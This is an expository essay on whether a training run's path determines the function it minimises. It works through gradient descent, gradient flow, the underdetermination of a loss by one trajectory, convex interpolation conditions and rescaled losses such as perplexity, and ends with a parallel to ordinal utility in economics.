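# Whether the path of a training run determines what it is minimising

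## What does it mean to say that a training run has an objective?

Training a neural network means adjusting a long list of numbers, its parameters, until the network does well on a set of examples. A function called the loss measures how badly the network does at each setting of the parameters, and the training program changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. A run's trajectory is the sequence of settings it passes through. Its objective is the function, if there is one, that the run can correctly be said to minimise. The obvious candidate is the nominal loss, the one the programmer wrote into the code, but many different functions decrease along the same trajectory.

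Researchers regularly claim that training "really" minimises something other than its stated loss, and some use this to explain why one training method gives better models than another. Nobody can check such a claim without first deciding what "minimises" means and what evidence would count against it.

### Gradient descent and gradient flow

The parameters of a network are the entries of the matrices and vectors that its layers apply to their input, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sets out. Large models have billions of them, but two are enough to show how training works. Call them x and y, and let the nominal loss be

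E(x, y) = ½(x² + 4y²).

This loss, which no real network has, is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0), and it curves four times as strongly in the y direction as in the x direction.

The gradient of a function lists how fast the function rises as each parameter grows. For E it is (x, 4y). The gradient points in the direction of fastest increase, so the opposite direction is the steepest way down, at least under the ordinary measure of distance (another measure can pick out another direction). Gradient descent is the rule that moves the parameters that way again and again:

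new parameters = old parameters − h × gradient of E at the old parameters.

The number h is the learning rate, or step size. If h = 0.2 and the run starts at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 4), so the first step is (−0.2, −0.8) and the run arrives at (0.8, 0.2). The gradient there is (0.8, 0.8), so the second step is (−0.16, −0.16) and the run arrives at (0.64, 0.04). The loss falls from 2.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.208. Most of the first drop comes from movement in y, the direction in which the bowl is steep.

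Real training sets are usually too large for the program to compute the gradient over every example at each step. The standard remedy, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes, is to use the average gradient over a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. This is (minibatch) stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Suppose E is the average of the losses on two examples, x² and 4y². From (1, 1), a run that draws one example at a time goes to either (0.6, 1) or (1, −0.6). A full-gradient step would go to the average of those two points, (0.8, 0.2), which no single minibatch step reaches.

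Theorists often replace the discrete steps with gradient flow, a smooth motion whose velocity is always minus the gradient. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) calls this the standard continuous-time model of gradient descent. On E, the flow from (1, 1) has x = e^(−t) and y = e^(−4t), so it moves down the curve y = x⁴. At time 0.2 it is at about (0.82, 0.45), whereas the discrete step of size 0.2 went to (0.8, 0.2).

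So the steps leave the smooth path immediately. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, put the gap after one step at order h². The example fits this, since reducing h to 0.02 cuts the gap in y from 0.25 to about 0.003. They therefore look for a modified loss whose own flow stays closer to the steps. The problem is worse for large steps. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, points out that theorists rely heavily on gradient flow even though it cannot approximate a path that overshoots and oscillates, as gradient descent on neural networks often does.

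### What the word "loss" covers

Some of the confusion about objectives is verbal. The alignment researcher Alex Turner separates four things people mean when they talk about a loss. The first is the physical computation that a machine carries out during training, which changes the network. The second is the mathematical function that idealises this computation and is the subject of the theorems. Third, people speak of a loss function as "representing" or being "aligned with" a goal, such as writing good novels. Fourth, they speak of an agent that wants its loss to be low.

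Turner would keep the physical and mathematical usages. He would drop talk of losses that represent goals, because it is unclear what we should expect to observe if a loss did represent a goal. He would allow talk of agents that want low loss, provided that speakers say what they mean by it. They might mean an agent that cares about the number in a particular memory register or one that cares about making correct predictions, and the two could behave very differently.

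E is a loss in the mathematical sense. The minibatch gradients in the example above belong to the physical loss, and the two differ there because the machine never evaluates the gradient of E at any step. To ask what objective a run has is to ask how the computations, the trajectory and some mathematical function are related.

Knowing what a training run minimises doesn't by itself establish what objective the trained model has, if any. Descent on E produced the parameters (0.64, 0.04), but those two numbers need not compute or represent E. The post *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* makes the same distinction, treating gradient descent as the optimiser and the network as its output, which may or may not be an optimiser itself. In the alignment literature, the training process's objective is called the base objective, and the objective of a learned system that does its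 own optimising is called a mesa-objective.

### Four senses of "the run descends f"

Let f be any function of the parameters. The statement that a run descends f can mean at least four things, which constrain f to different degrees.

1. Decrease: f is lower at later points of the trajectory than at earlier ones.
2. Right angles: the path heads downhill on f and crosses its level sets at right angles. A level set is a set of points where f has the same value, like a contour line on a map.
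3. Velocity: the speed and direction of the motion equal minus the gradient of f at each moment.
4. Step: each discrete step equals minus h times the gradient of f.

Decrease is a very weak condition. The function x² + y², the squared distance from the bottom of the bowl, falls from 2 to 0.68 to 0.4112 over the two steps worked out above, so the run descends it in this sense. But its level sets are circles, which the flow on E crosses at a slant. E² has the same level sets as E, so the flow crosses them at right angles, but its gradient at (1, 1) is (5, 20), five times that of E. A flow on E² would follow the same path but start five times as fast, so of these three functions only E gives the right velocity.

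For smooth motion, the conditions are nested. If the velocity equals minus the gradient, the path crosses the level sets at right angles, and if it does that while heading downhill, f decreases. The step condition restricts f the most, because it has to match what the program does, but it does not guarantee that f decreases. In the same example with h = 0.6, the first step is minus h times the gradient of E and goes from (1, 1) to (0.4, −1.4), but E rises from 2.5 to 4.

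This also happens in practical neural networks. Cohen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer, a kind of image-recognition network, on part of a standard set of small photographs, using the full gradient and a learning rate h of 0.01. Around step 2,900, the largest curvature of the loss reached 2/h, the value above which steps on a bowl-shaped loss overshoot by more each time. From then on, in a regime called the edge of stability, the loss rose and fell over short stretches while declining over long ones. Every step still satisfied the step condition for the nominal loss, but the loss no longer decreased consistently along the raw trajectory. It fell steadily only along what Cohen and colleagues call the central flow, a curve that averages out the oscillations.

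A proof that an optimiser minimises some unexpected function often establishes only one of the four conditions, that the function decreases. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) studies a family of optimisers that keep a running average of past gradients, in an idealised version with very small steps. The function that these optimisers are meant to minimise need not fall steadily along their path, so the paper constructs an auxiliary function that does, and says that the motion "minimizes" it. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function (a strict one, if it falls along every path except at resting points), and it is useful for proving convergence. Its decrease doesn't imply that the path follows the function's steepest descent. The auxiliary function also depends on both the parameters and the running average, so it is defined on a different space from the nominal loss.

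Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) make a bolder claim in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, that SGD minimises the average of a potential that generally differs from the loss whose gradients the program computes. They start from the steady state, the spread of parameter values that SGD eventually settles into, and define the potential so that it is low where the steady state puts most of its probability. The potential equals the nominal loss only if minibatch noise is equally strong in all directions. In the small image networks they measured, the noise was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the available dimensions. Their theorem shows a steady fall in a quantity defined on a whole probability distribution over parameters, in a continuous-time model, given assumptions about the steady state and about the part of the motion that goes round in circles. "SGD minimises the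 potential" is therefore true of the distribution, in the decrease sense, but a single run need not lower the potential at each step.

*Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, the post mentioned earlier, argues more simply that because gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, including at poor local minima and saddle points, its "true objective" must be a quantity built from the gradient. In the comments, the post's author conceded that the formula was wrong and that the true objective is not unique, since one could rescale it or add a constant. One possible repaired formula is the squared length of the gradient, which for E is x² + 16y². It decreases along the example run, from 17 to 1.28 to about 0.44, but the flow on E doesn't cross this quantity's level sets at right angles. On a loss with a hilltop, it doesn't always decrease either, because the gradient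 is tiny near the summit and grows as the run moves away. A quantity can therefore be zero wherever a process stops without being what the process minimises.

*How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) makes a stronger claim, which is about the updates themselves but holds only approximately. It approximates an optimiser that depends on past steps with one that depends only on the current parameters, and interprets the correction term as a change to the loss.

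### Three bodies of evidence

How many functions fit a run also depends on what the investigator has to go on.

A single recorded trajectory is the least informative case, because at best it reveals the gradient at the points the run visited. If h is known, the two steps from (1, 1) determine the gradient at (1, 1) and at (0.8, 0.2), but not elsewhere. Infinitely many functions therefore satisfy any of the four conditions for that run. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well. Even a run of a million steps visits only a million points, in a space that may have billions of dimensions.

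An investigator who has the training code can work out the whole vector field, the rule that gives the direction and speed of movement at every point, whether or not the run visited it. The field depends on the optimiser as well as on the loss. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) suggests that two optimisers working on one loss can amount, approximately, to gradient flow on two different functions. Suppose that the field is (−x, −4y) everywhere and that distance is the ordinary kind. Then only E plus a constant meets the velocity condition, because two functions with the same gradient everywhere can differ only by a constant. In that sense the field makes E identifiable, meaning recoverable up to a stated class of equivalent answers. Other functions still meet the weaker conditions. E² meets the right-angle condition, and x² + y² meets the decrease condition.

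There may also be no function that fits. If the weights return to where they began, no function of them can have decreased along the whole path. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that in their continuous-time model of SGD, under the assumptions mentioned above, the most likely trajectories are closed loops. To look for these loops in practice, they trained a small network for 100,000 passes over shrunken images of handwritten digits, and found slow periodic components in the path of the weights. These components were smeared out rather than sharply peaked, so the experimental evidence for loops is indirect.

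The remaining kind of evidence comes from runs with a different learning rate, batch size or data, which can distinguish between functions that fit everything observed so far. With h = 0.4, the first step from (1, 1) goes to (0.6, −0.6), as E and the step rule predict, while a function fitted to the steps at h = 0.2 will generally predict a different point. Some pairs still cannot be distinguished this way, because E with h = 0.2 and 2E with h = 0.1 produce identical steps and continue to do so if both learning rates double. Even when a candidate's prediction fails, one can argue that changing the learning rate changed the objective. These runs can therefore rule out candidates only if we have already decided which changes to a run should leave its objective the same.

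## Which functions could a single observed path be descending?

Suppose an investigator has the complete record of one run, but not the code or a second run, and uses Euclidean distance in parameter space. If the run follows the gradient of some function f, the record barely constrains f away from the points the run visited.

### What a smooth path fixes

Let γ(t) be the parameters at time t and γ′(t) the velocity. If the motion is gradient flow on f, the gradient of f at γ(t) is −γ′(t), so the velocity supplies the gradient at every point of the path. By the chain rule, f changes along the path at a rate equal to the dot product of its gradient with the velocity, which is −|γ′(t)|². Adding up the changes from time a to time b gives

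f(γ(a)) − f(γ(b)) = ∫ |γ′(t)|² dt, integrated from a to b.

The drop in f is therefore the integral of the squared speed. *Self-contracted curves are gradient flows of convex functions* (Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant, 2018) starts from this formula to reconstruct a function from a curve. The formula implies that two functions that produce the same motion differ only by a constant along the path.

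Functions that produce the same path can differ completely away from it. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* (2023) notes that gradient flow depends only on the objective along the curve it traces. For example, E = ½x² + 2y² has gradient (x, 4y) and ½x² − 2y² has gradient (x, −4y), so the gradients coincide wherever y = 0. From (1, 0), the flow on either function is (e^(−t), 0), which runs along the x axis to the origin. Both functions fall by ½ on the way, which equals the integral of the squared speed e^(−2t). Gradient descent with h = 0.2 also takes the same steps on both, with x going from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. But the origin is the minimum of E, while for the other function it is a saddle, the lowest point in the x direction and the highest in the y direction. An investigator who saw only this run could not tell whether it had settled at a minimum.

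Starting slightly off the axis would distinguish E from the saddle. From (1, 0.001), each step multiplies y by 0.2 on E and by 1.8 on the saddle, so after ten steps y is about 10⁻¹⁰ on E and about 0.36 on the saddle. But this would require a second path, and the investigator has only one.

The path fixes how the gradient changes in the direction of travel, because it supplies the gradient at neighbouring points. In the example, this sets the curvature in x to 1, but the curvature in y could be any number, positive or negative. More generally, the run stays the same if we add to f any smooth function whose value and gradient are zero everywhere on the path, such as y² times any smooth function of x and y.

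### Nearly every path is a gradient path of something

One might hope that many paths would fail to be gradient paths at all, so that finding a suitable f would still tell us something. Few fail. Take any smooth arc, with both its ends, that never stops and never crosses itself. A function with this arc as its gradient path is easy to build:

1. Extend the arc slightly at both ends and surround it with a tube, thin enough that each point in the tube has a single nearest point on the arc.
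2. Give every point in the tube the value that the squared-speed formula assigns to its nearest point on the arc.
3. Fade this function smoothly to zero before the wall of the tube, leaving it unchanged close to the arc.
4. Add any smooth function that is zero inside the tube.

On the arc, the gradient is parallel to the path, because moving straight across the tube doesn't change the function's value. The gradient has the right size because the formula sets how fast the value falls along the arc. The last step lets the function take any shape outside the tube, including one with much deeper minima that the run passes by.

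*Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (2024) gives a harder construction of this kind, in which the path also converges to a resting point. It starts with a spiral and constructs a smooth function that has exactly this spiral as a gradient-flow trajectory. In polar coordinates the spiral is θ = log(log(1/r)), which winds round the origin infinitely often, but very slowly. Starting from r = ½, it completes its first turn when r is about 10⁻¹⁶¹.

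A path that follows gradient flow cannot form a closed loop, such as those in Chaudhari and Soatto's model of SGD, because no function can decrease all the way round a loop. For the same reason, the path cannot cross itself. If the function is smooth, the path also cannot stop and later start again, because the gradient is zero where it stops. But it can stay within a bounded region and never converge. *Asymptotic behaviour of self-contracted planar curves and gradient orbits of convex functions* (Daniilidis, Ley and Sabourau, 2008) cites a smooth function, due to Palis and de Melo, whose gradient trajectories all do this.

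The record of an actual run is a finite list of points, and it constrains f even less. The list is a run of gradient descent with learning rate h exactly when the gradient of f at each point except the last equals (this point − next point)/h. If the points are all distinct, we can draw a small ball around each one so that no two balls overlap. In each ball we put a linear function with the required gradient and fade it smoothly to zero towards the edge. The sum of these pieces is a smooth function, and gradient descent on it from the first point, with learning rate h, reproduces the list exactly.

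This construction does not set the heights of the planes, so the function can take any values at the visited points, whereas in the smooth case the path determined the drop in f. For example, the run from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.2) to (0.64, 0.04) is exact gradient descent on a function that equals 0, 10 and 20 at those three points, and so rises at every step.

How the points arose also makes no difference. Successive steps of SGD use gradients of different minibatch losses, but if the run never revisits a point, full-gradient descent on some fixed function would produce the same points. The same is true of a list of points drawn by hand. A list with repetitions can also qualify, because discrete steps can jump back to an earlier point. For example, on E with h = 0.5, a run that starts at (0, 1) alternates forever between (0, 1) and (0, −1). With h constant, a list fails only if it returns to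 a point and then leaves it by a different step.

### Which paths remain if f is convex?

The obvious remedy is to assume something about f. The standard assumption in optimisation theory is convexity, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph of f never passes below the graph. This assumption rules out the saddle but allows E.

On a convex function, the downhill direction makes an acute angle with the line to any lower point. Every later point of a gradient path is lower, so the path is always getting closer to all the points it has yet to visit. Daniilidis and colleagues named curves of this sort self-contracted. Formally, for any three times t₁ < t₂ < t₃, γ(t₂) is at least as close to γ(t₃) as γ(t₁) is. The stronger property that gradient flow on a convex function actually has is

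γ′(t) · (γ(s) − γ(t)) > 0 for every later time s,

as long as the path is still moving at time t. This is the acute-angle condition, and a curve that meets it is strongly self-contracted.

If a path follows a circle of radius 1 at unit speed, the left-hand side for two points separated by an angle u is sin u, which is positive only up to half a turn. A quarter-turn arc therefore satisfies the restriction. An arc of three quarters of a turn violates it and so cannot be a gradient path of any convex function, though the tube construction shows that it is still a gradient path of some smooth function.

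*Rectifiability of self-contracted curves in the Euclidean space and applications* (Daniilidis, David and colleagues, 2012) proves that self-contraction also limits a path's length to at most a constant times its diameter, the greatest distance between two of its points. The constant depends on the number of dimensions n, and the proof involves factors as small as (1/3)^(2n+1), so the bound is unlikely to be a practical test for a network with a billion parameters.

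Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant prove the converse, that any strongly self-contracted curve that is regular enough is a gradient path of some convex function, up to reparameterisation. The function reproduces the curve's route but perhaps not the speed along it. A curve is regular enough if, over any distance s along it, the direction of travel changes by at most a constant times s^α, for some α greater than ½. Any smooth arc that includes both its ends satisfies this.

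Their proof prescribes f on the curve and then extends it to the whole space. Let t and s now measure distance along the curve, and let the slope of f at distance t be e^(−bt), where b is a number still to be chosen. This settles both the values and the gradients of f on the curve. An extension theorem by Azagra and Mudarra gives the conditions under which such data belong to a convex function on the whole space. It is enough that the tangent plane at each point of the curve lies strictly below the values of f at all the other points. The tangent plane at a later point always passes below the earlier values, because the slope decreases along the curve. For the opposite direction, Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant need

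(1 − e^(−b(s−t)))/b < γ′(t) · (γ(s) − γ(t)) whenever t < s.

The left-hand side is never more than 1/b. If the two points are far apart along the curve, strong self-contraction keeps the right-hand side above a fixed multiple of s − t, so a large b is sufficient. If they are close together, both sides are close to s − t. The left-hand side is smaller than s − t by about b(s − t)²/2, and the right-hand side by at most a constant times (s − t)^(2α+1). When α is greater than ½, that exponent is greater than 2, so a large enough b again makes the inequality hold, which is the reason for the regularity condition.

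For the quarter circle, b = 1 works, and the motion slows as it goes round, with speed e^(−u) after an angle u. A point moving round the same quarter circle at constant speed isn't following gradient flow on any convex function, because that would require u < sin u, which is false. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025) helps to explain this by proving that, under gradient flow on a smooth convex function f, the graph of f against time is convex. Since that graph has slope −|γ′|², the speed can never increase. A recorded motion may therefore follow a route that gradient flow on a convex function could take, but at speeds that rule out such a flow. Whether changing only the speed changes the objective is a separate question.

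A corollary of the theorem limits what we can infer from even a well-behaved path. A function is quasiconvex if, for every level, the set of points where it is at or below that level is convex. Such a function has a single basin but may have long flattening slopes, as log(1 + E) does. Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant show that if a quasiconvex function has a unique minimum and grows without bound in every direction, a sufficiently regular gradient path of it is also a gradient path of some convex function, up to reparameterisation. For log(1 + E), the convex function can be E. They note that, in general, the convex function's level sets may differ from those of the original. So an investigator cannot tell from the route alone whether f is convex or merely quasiconvex, and knowing that f has convex level sets is not enough to determine their shape away from the path.

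The spiral e^(−λt)(cos t, sin t) is strongly self-contracted only if λ is greater than about 0.274, which means its distance from the centre shrinks by a factor of more than 5.6 in each turn. The theorem applies to any finite stretch of such a spiral, but not to the whole infinite spiral, because its direction has no limit at the centre. Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant leave that case open. Daniilidis, Ley and Sabourau have constructed a convex function whose gradient paths spiral for ever.

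### Testing a finite run

For a list of points, the corresponding question is whether a function of a given kind has specified gradients at those points. Theorists call this an interpolation problem, and they study it mainly to work out how badly an optimisation method can perform. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015), in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*, solved it for convex functions whose curvature is at most L. Let the points be xᵢ, with gradients gᵢ and values fᵢ. A suitable function exists if and only if, for every pair i and j,

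fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼ · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + |gᵢ − gⱼ|²/(2L).

Without the last term, the inequality requires each tangent plane to lie at or below the other values, which is the condition for convexity. The last term cannot be replaced with a separate rule that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between the points. Taylor and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Let the value be 1 and the gradient −2 at x = −1, and let the value be 0 and the gradient −1 at x = 0. These data obey both rules with L = 1. But the tangent at 0 reaches 1 at x = −1, so a convex function must follow that straight line between the two points. Its slope would then have to jump from −2 to −1 at x = −1, so no smooth convex function fits the data, however large L is.

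The run from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.2) to (0.64, 0.04) with h = 0.2 shows what the condition can do. Three points give two gradients, (1, 4) at the start and (0.8, 0.8) at the middle point. The values of f are unknown, but adding the inequality for the pair to the same inequality with i and j exchanged eliminates them. If d₀ and d₁ are the two steps, what remains is

|d₀|² − d₀ · d₁ ≥ |d₁ − d₀|²/(hL).

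The left-hand side is 0.52 and the right-hand side is 2.056/L, so L must be at least 3.95. Any convex function that produced this run must therefore curve almost as sharply somewhere as E, whose greatest curvature is 4. The condition also limits how far f can have dropped on the first step, where E drops by 2.1.

| Assumption about f | Possible drop in f on the first step |
|---|---|
| Smooth | Any number, including a negative one |
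| Curvature between −10 and 10 | 0.66 to 3.54 |
| Convex | 0.80 to 3.40 |
| Convex, curvature at most 10 | 1.31 to 2.89 |
| Convex, curvature at most 4 | 2.085 to 2.115 |

The second row uses a version of the condition for functions that need not be convex. De Klerk (2026) presents this version and credits it to the same three researchers. For distinct points, it always holds when L is large enough. This confirms that smoothness excludes nothing unless a limit on curvature is also stated.

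Some three-point runs fit no convex function at any L. With h = 0.2, the run from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0) to (0.4, 0) is an example, because |d₀|² − d₀ · d₁ is negative. The slope doubles between the first two points as the run goes downhill, and a convex function's slope cannot increase in the direction of descent. A non-convex function with a curvature of −5 between those points would fit.

A longer run can be inconsistent with every convex function even when each pair of its gradients fits one. *Finite Step Performance of First-order Methods Using Interpolation Conditions Without Function Evaluations* (Lee and Seiler, 2020) treats the case in which only points and gradients are available, as in a recorded run. The test for convexity is then cyclic monotonicity, which requires that around any cycle of points, the dot products of each gradient with the displacement to the next point sum to zero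 or less. The outward spiral (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 2), (−1, 3) with h = 1 gives three gradients that pass this test in pairs. But the cycle from the first point to the third, then to the second and back to the first has a total of +1, so no convex function fits all three. The number of cycles grows factorially with the length of the run. It takes fewer checks to treat the function values fᵢ as unknowns and test all the pairwise inequalities together, since there are only about N² of them for N points.

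Convexity restricts discrete steps less than it restricts smooth motion. A run that cycles through the corners of an equilateral triangle satisfies the condition of Taylor and colleagues if L is at least 3/h. Gradient flow on a convex function could never cycle like this, but gradient descent can do so by overshooting when its steps are this large relative to the curvature.

### Why real training runs are a severe case

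In general, the loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters, so the tests for convexity don't apply. A limit on curvature is more realistic, but it would have to be high, because the largest curvature reached 2/h in the runs that Cohen and colleagues studied. With L = 2/h, the limit requires only that the difference between two successive steps be at most twice as long as the earlier step. Any two steps of equal length meet this requirement, whatever their directions.

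The ambiguity is much worse in models with many parameters. A run of N steps stays within a flat subspace of at most N dimensions, just as the run from (1, 0) stayed on the x axis. If f fits the run, then so does f plus c times the squared distance from that subspace, for any number c, positive or negative, because the added term and its gradient are both zero on the subspace. For a million steps in a model with a billion parameters, at least 99.9% of the dimensions lie outside the subspace. With a large negative c, the entire run moves along a ridge, and the function decreases away from it in all of those dimensions.

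Even the assumption that f is quadratic, the simplest kind of curved function, would not be enough. A quadratic function of a billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁷ independent second derivatives, and a million gradients supply only 10¹⁵ numbers. The shortage already appears with two parameters and two steps. The run from (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2) fits E, but it fits

½(−3x² + 2xy + 3.75y²) + 3x − 0.75y

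equally well, and this function is a saddle. One more step would have settled the matter in two dimensions, provided that f really is quadratic. An investigator who knows the form of the loss and lacks only a few constants is in a far better position.

### Familiar losses that fall during training

Most of the functions above are contrived, but familiar losses can also fall while a program minimises a different one. A classifier's nominal loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. *On the implicit minimization of alternative loss functions when training deep networks* tracked other losses that fell during training on cross-entropy.

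One training run can easily lower several losses at once. With two classes, let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−m)), and the hinge loss is 1 − m when m is below 1 and zero otherwise. When the margin of an example rises from 0 to 1, its cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.31 and its hinge loss falls from 1 to 0. If training raises every margin, then every loss that decreases with the margin must fall.

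When some margins shrink, one loss can fall while another rises. Suppose two examples each have a margin of 1, and training moves one to 3 and the other to 0.5. The total cross-entropy falls from 0.63 to 0.52, while the total hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.5. A second loss falling throughout a run is therefore a real finding, but it shows only that the loss meets the decrease condition, which many functions meet at once. The direction of movement is a sharper test. If two examples have margins of 0 and 2, and the margins are the coordinates, the downhill direction for cross-entropy raises both margins, the first about four times as much as the second. The downhill direction for the hinge loss raises only the first.

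A theorem can link two losses even more loosely than this, by showing that one is an upper bound on the other. *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning* (Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues, 2020) proves that cross-entropy is an upper bound on one pairwise loss, a type of loss that rewards a network for placing examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. The paper interprets training on cross-entropy as an approximate way of minimising that pairwise loss. But a loss can rise while its upper bound falls. For example, the bound could fall from 5 to 3 while the loss rises from 1 to 2. Methods that minimise a function through upper bounds normally avoid this by choosing, at each step, a bound that equals the function at the current point. Unless cross-entropy meets that condition, a fall in it lowers the maximum possible value of the pairwise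 loss but doesn't establish that the pairwise loss decreased.

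## Does a rescaled loss count as a different objective?

A motion can follow the right route for gradient flow on some function but at the wrong speed. Rescaling a loss has exactly this effect. Let g be a function whose slope is positive everywhere, so that g(f) rises whenever f does. By the chain rule,

gradient of g(f) = g′(f) × gradient of f.

The gradient of g(f) points the same way as the gradient of f and is g′(f) times as long, so gradient flow on g(f) traces the same path as gradient flow on f, at g′(f) times the speed. Durand-Cartagena and Lemenant prove more generally that if a curve's velocity is −m(t) times the gradient of f, for some positive and continuous m, then the motion is ordinary gradient flow on f when timed by a clock that runs m(t) times as fast.

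Rescaling a loss can greatly change the speed of gradient flow. Along the x axis, the flow on E = ½(x² + 4y²) takes 2.3 units of time to get from x = 1 to x = 0.1. The flow on E² takes 49.5 and the flow on √E takes 1.3. The flow on √E reaches the origin at time 1.41, while the other two only approach it.

For discrete steps, a learning-rate schedule plays the role that rescaling time plays in continuous gradient flow. Gradient descent on g(f) with learning rate h/g′(f), recomputed at each step, takes the same steps as gradient descent on f with learning rate h.

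### Perplexity and cross-entropy

A language model's cross-entropy L on a text is the average negative log-probability it gave to each successive token (word or word fragment). With natural logarithms, L is measured in nats and perplexity is e^L. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 possible tokens has a perplexity of 20.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the cross-entropy, and its slope with respect to L is also e^L, which is about 20.1 at 3 nats and 7.4 at 2 nats. Full-batch descent on perplexity, which uses the whole dataset at every step, is therefore descent on cross-entropy with each step multiplied by e^L. Suppose a run on perplexity keeps its learning rate at 0.001 while the cross-entropy falls from 3 nats to 2. A run on cross-entropy whose learning rate fell from 0.0201 to 0.0074 would produce the same parameters, so the parameters can't be used to tell which loss was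 minimised.

### Do the directions determine the loss up to rescaling?

Suppose an investigator knows the direction of steepest descent at every point, under Euclidean distance, but not the speed. Let f₁ and f₂ be smooth functions that both have these directions, so that the gradient of f₂ is λ times the gradient of f₁, where λ is positive but can vary from point to point. Near any point where the gradients are not zero, f₂ must be an increasing function of f₁:

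1. Because the gradient of f₁ is not zero, f₁ can serve as one coordinate near the point, with the other coordinates running along its level sets.
2. A movement v along a level set of f₁ is at right angles to the gradient of f₁, and hence to the gradient of f₂. So f₂ doesn't change either.
3. Since f₂ changes only when f₁ does, f₂ = g(f₁) for some function g.
4. By the chain rule, g′(f₁) = λ, which is positive, so g is increasing.

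*On the Exact Linearization and Control of Flat Discrete-time Systems* (2022) uses the same change of coordinates to prove a version for several functions at once. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) uses the same idea to count the quantities that gradient flow leaves unchanged. If h is unchanged then so is h², but their gradients are parallel, so h² adds no new constraint. *An Equivalence Result on the Order of Differentiability in Frobenius' Theorem* (Hosoya, 2025) shows that the result holds even for functions that aren't smooth, provided the directions change at a limited rate and the level sets are smooth.

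Hosoya also states when a field of directions gives the gradient directions of some function. In three or more dimensions, there may be no such function. For example, if the field is (−y, x, 1), someone who circles the z axis once at a distance of 1, always moving at right angles to the field, ends up 2π away from the starting height, so the would-be level surface is a spiral ramp that never closes.

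This test is more lenient than requiring a function whose negative gradient equals the velocity. Suppose a motion takes the steepest route down E, along the curve y = x⁴, at a constant speed of 1. No function has this velocity as its negative gradient, because gradient flow on a function with a slope of 1 everywhere runs in straight lines. Requiring the speed to match would therefore mean that the motion has no objective, even though it always heads down E as steeply as possible. This is a good reason not to require it.

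### Separate basins

The proof works only near a point. Over a larger region it can fail, because a level set may come in several disconnected pieces. The function

f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y²

has two minima, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both with value 0, and a saddle between them at the origin, with value 1. Each level set below 1 consists of two separate loops, one round each minimum. Let F equal f everywhere except in the right-hand basin, where f is below 1 and x is positive, and let F = f − (1 − f)³ there. The slope of this transformation is 1 + 3(1 − f)², which is always positive, and the two formulas join smoothly enough at f = 1 for second derivatives to be continuous.

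F and f have the same downhill direction at every point. But f is 0 at both minima, while F is 0 at the left-hand minimum and −1 at the right-hand one. No single function g turns f into F, since g(0) would have to be both 0 and −1. So knowing the downhill direction at every point isn't enough to tell which basin is deeper. Hosoya proves that a single increasing function relates two such losses over the whole region if the region and all the level sets are connected.

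The same problem arises in oceanography. *Neutral surface topology* (Stanley, 2019) studies surfaces in the ocean along which water can move without a buoyant force pushing it back. On an ideal surface, the gradients of density and pressure are parallel, so density is constant along each pressure contour. On an approximate surface that Stanley computed from climate data, one pressure level has separate contours in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, with a different density on each. Stanley therefore divides the surface into regions with a single contour for each pressure and fits a separate function in each region. The functions agree at the saddles where regions meet. In the example above, the two basins are such regions, and both formulas give 1 at the saddle.

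### What survives a rescaling, and a parallel in economics

Applying an increasing transformation g to a loss f preserves its level sets, its critical points and the order of its values. If only the gradient directions are known, they determine which of two points has the lower loss when a downhill path joins them, but they don't determine which of two basins has the lower minimum. At a critical point, the transformation multiplies every curvature by the same number, g′(f), so minima remain minima and the ratios between curvatures in different directions stay the same. The curvatures themselves change. At a minimum where cross-entropy is 2 nats, for example, perplexity curves 7.4 times as sharply. The transformation can also make a convex loss non-convex, as can happen when log(1 + E) replaces E.

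Rescaling a loss can also change the ratios between improvements. When cross-entropy falls from 4 nats to 3 and then to 2, the two improvements are equal, but perplexity falls by 34.5 and then by 12.7. Whether a run shows diminishing returns therefore depends on which measure one plots.

Economists have long argued about which of these features matter. A utility function gives a higher number to an option that a person prefers. On the ordinal view, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. An order is enough for the model of choice in the textbook chapter *rationality preferences and utility theory*, in which fully informed people take the available option they rank highest. With cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers also matter. Economists now define it as utility that is unique up to positive linear transformations,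 which means the only changes allowed are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Moscati (2013) dates its entry into economics to between 1909 and 1944, in the middle of the ordinal revolution, which it might seem to contradict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ordinal view of preferences now appears to dominate in economics and psychology.

A level set of a loss corresponds to an indifference curve, a set of options that someone values equally. The parallel is imperfect because a training run has a speed and a shopper's choices don't. If we know the learning rate, the velocity determines the loss up to an added constant, which is more than cardinal utility requires. But the programmer can vary the learning rate, and the steps show only the product of the learning rate and the gradient. We can therefore infer something about the loss from the speed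 only if we already know the learning rate schedule.

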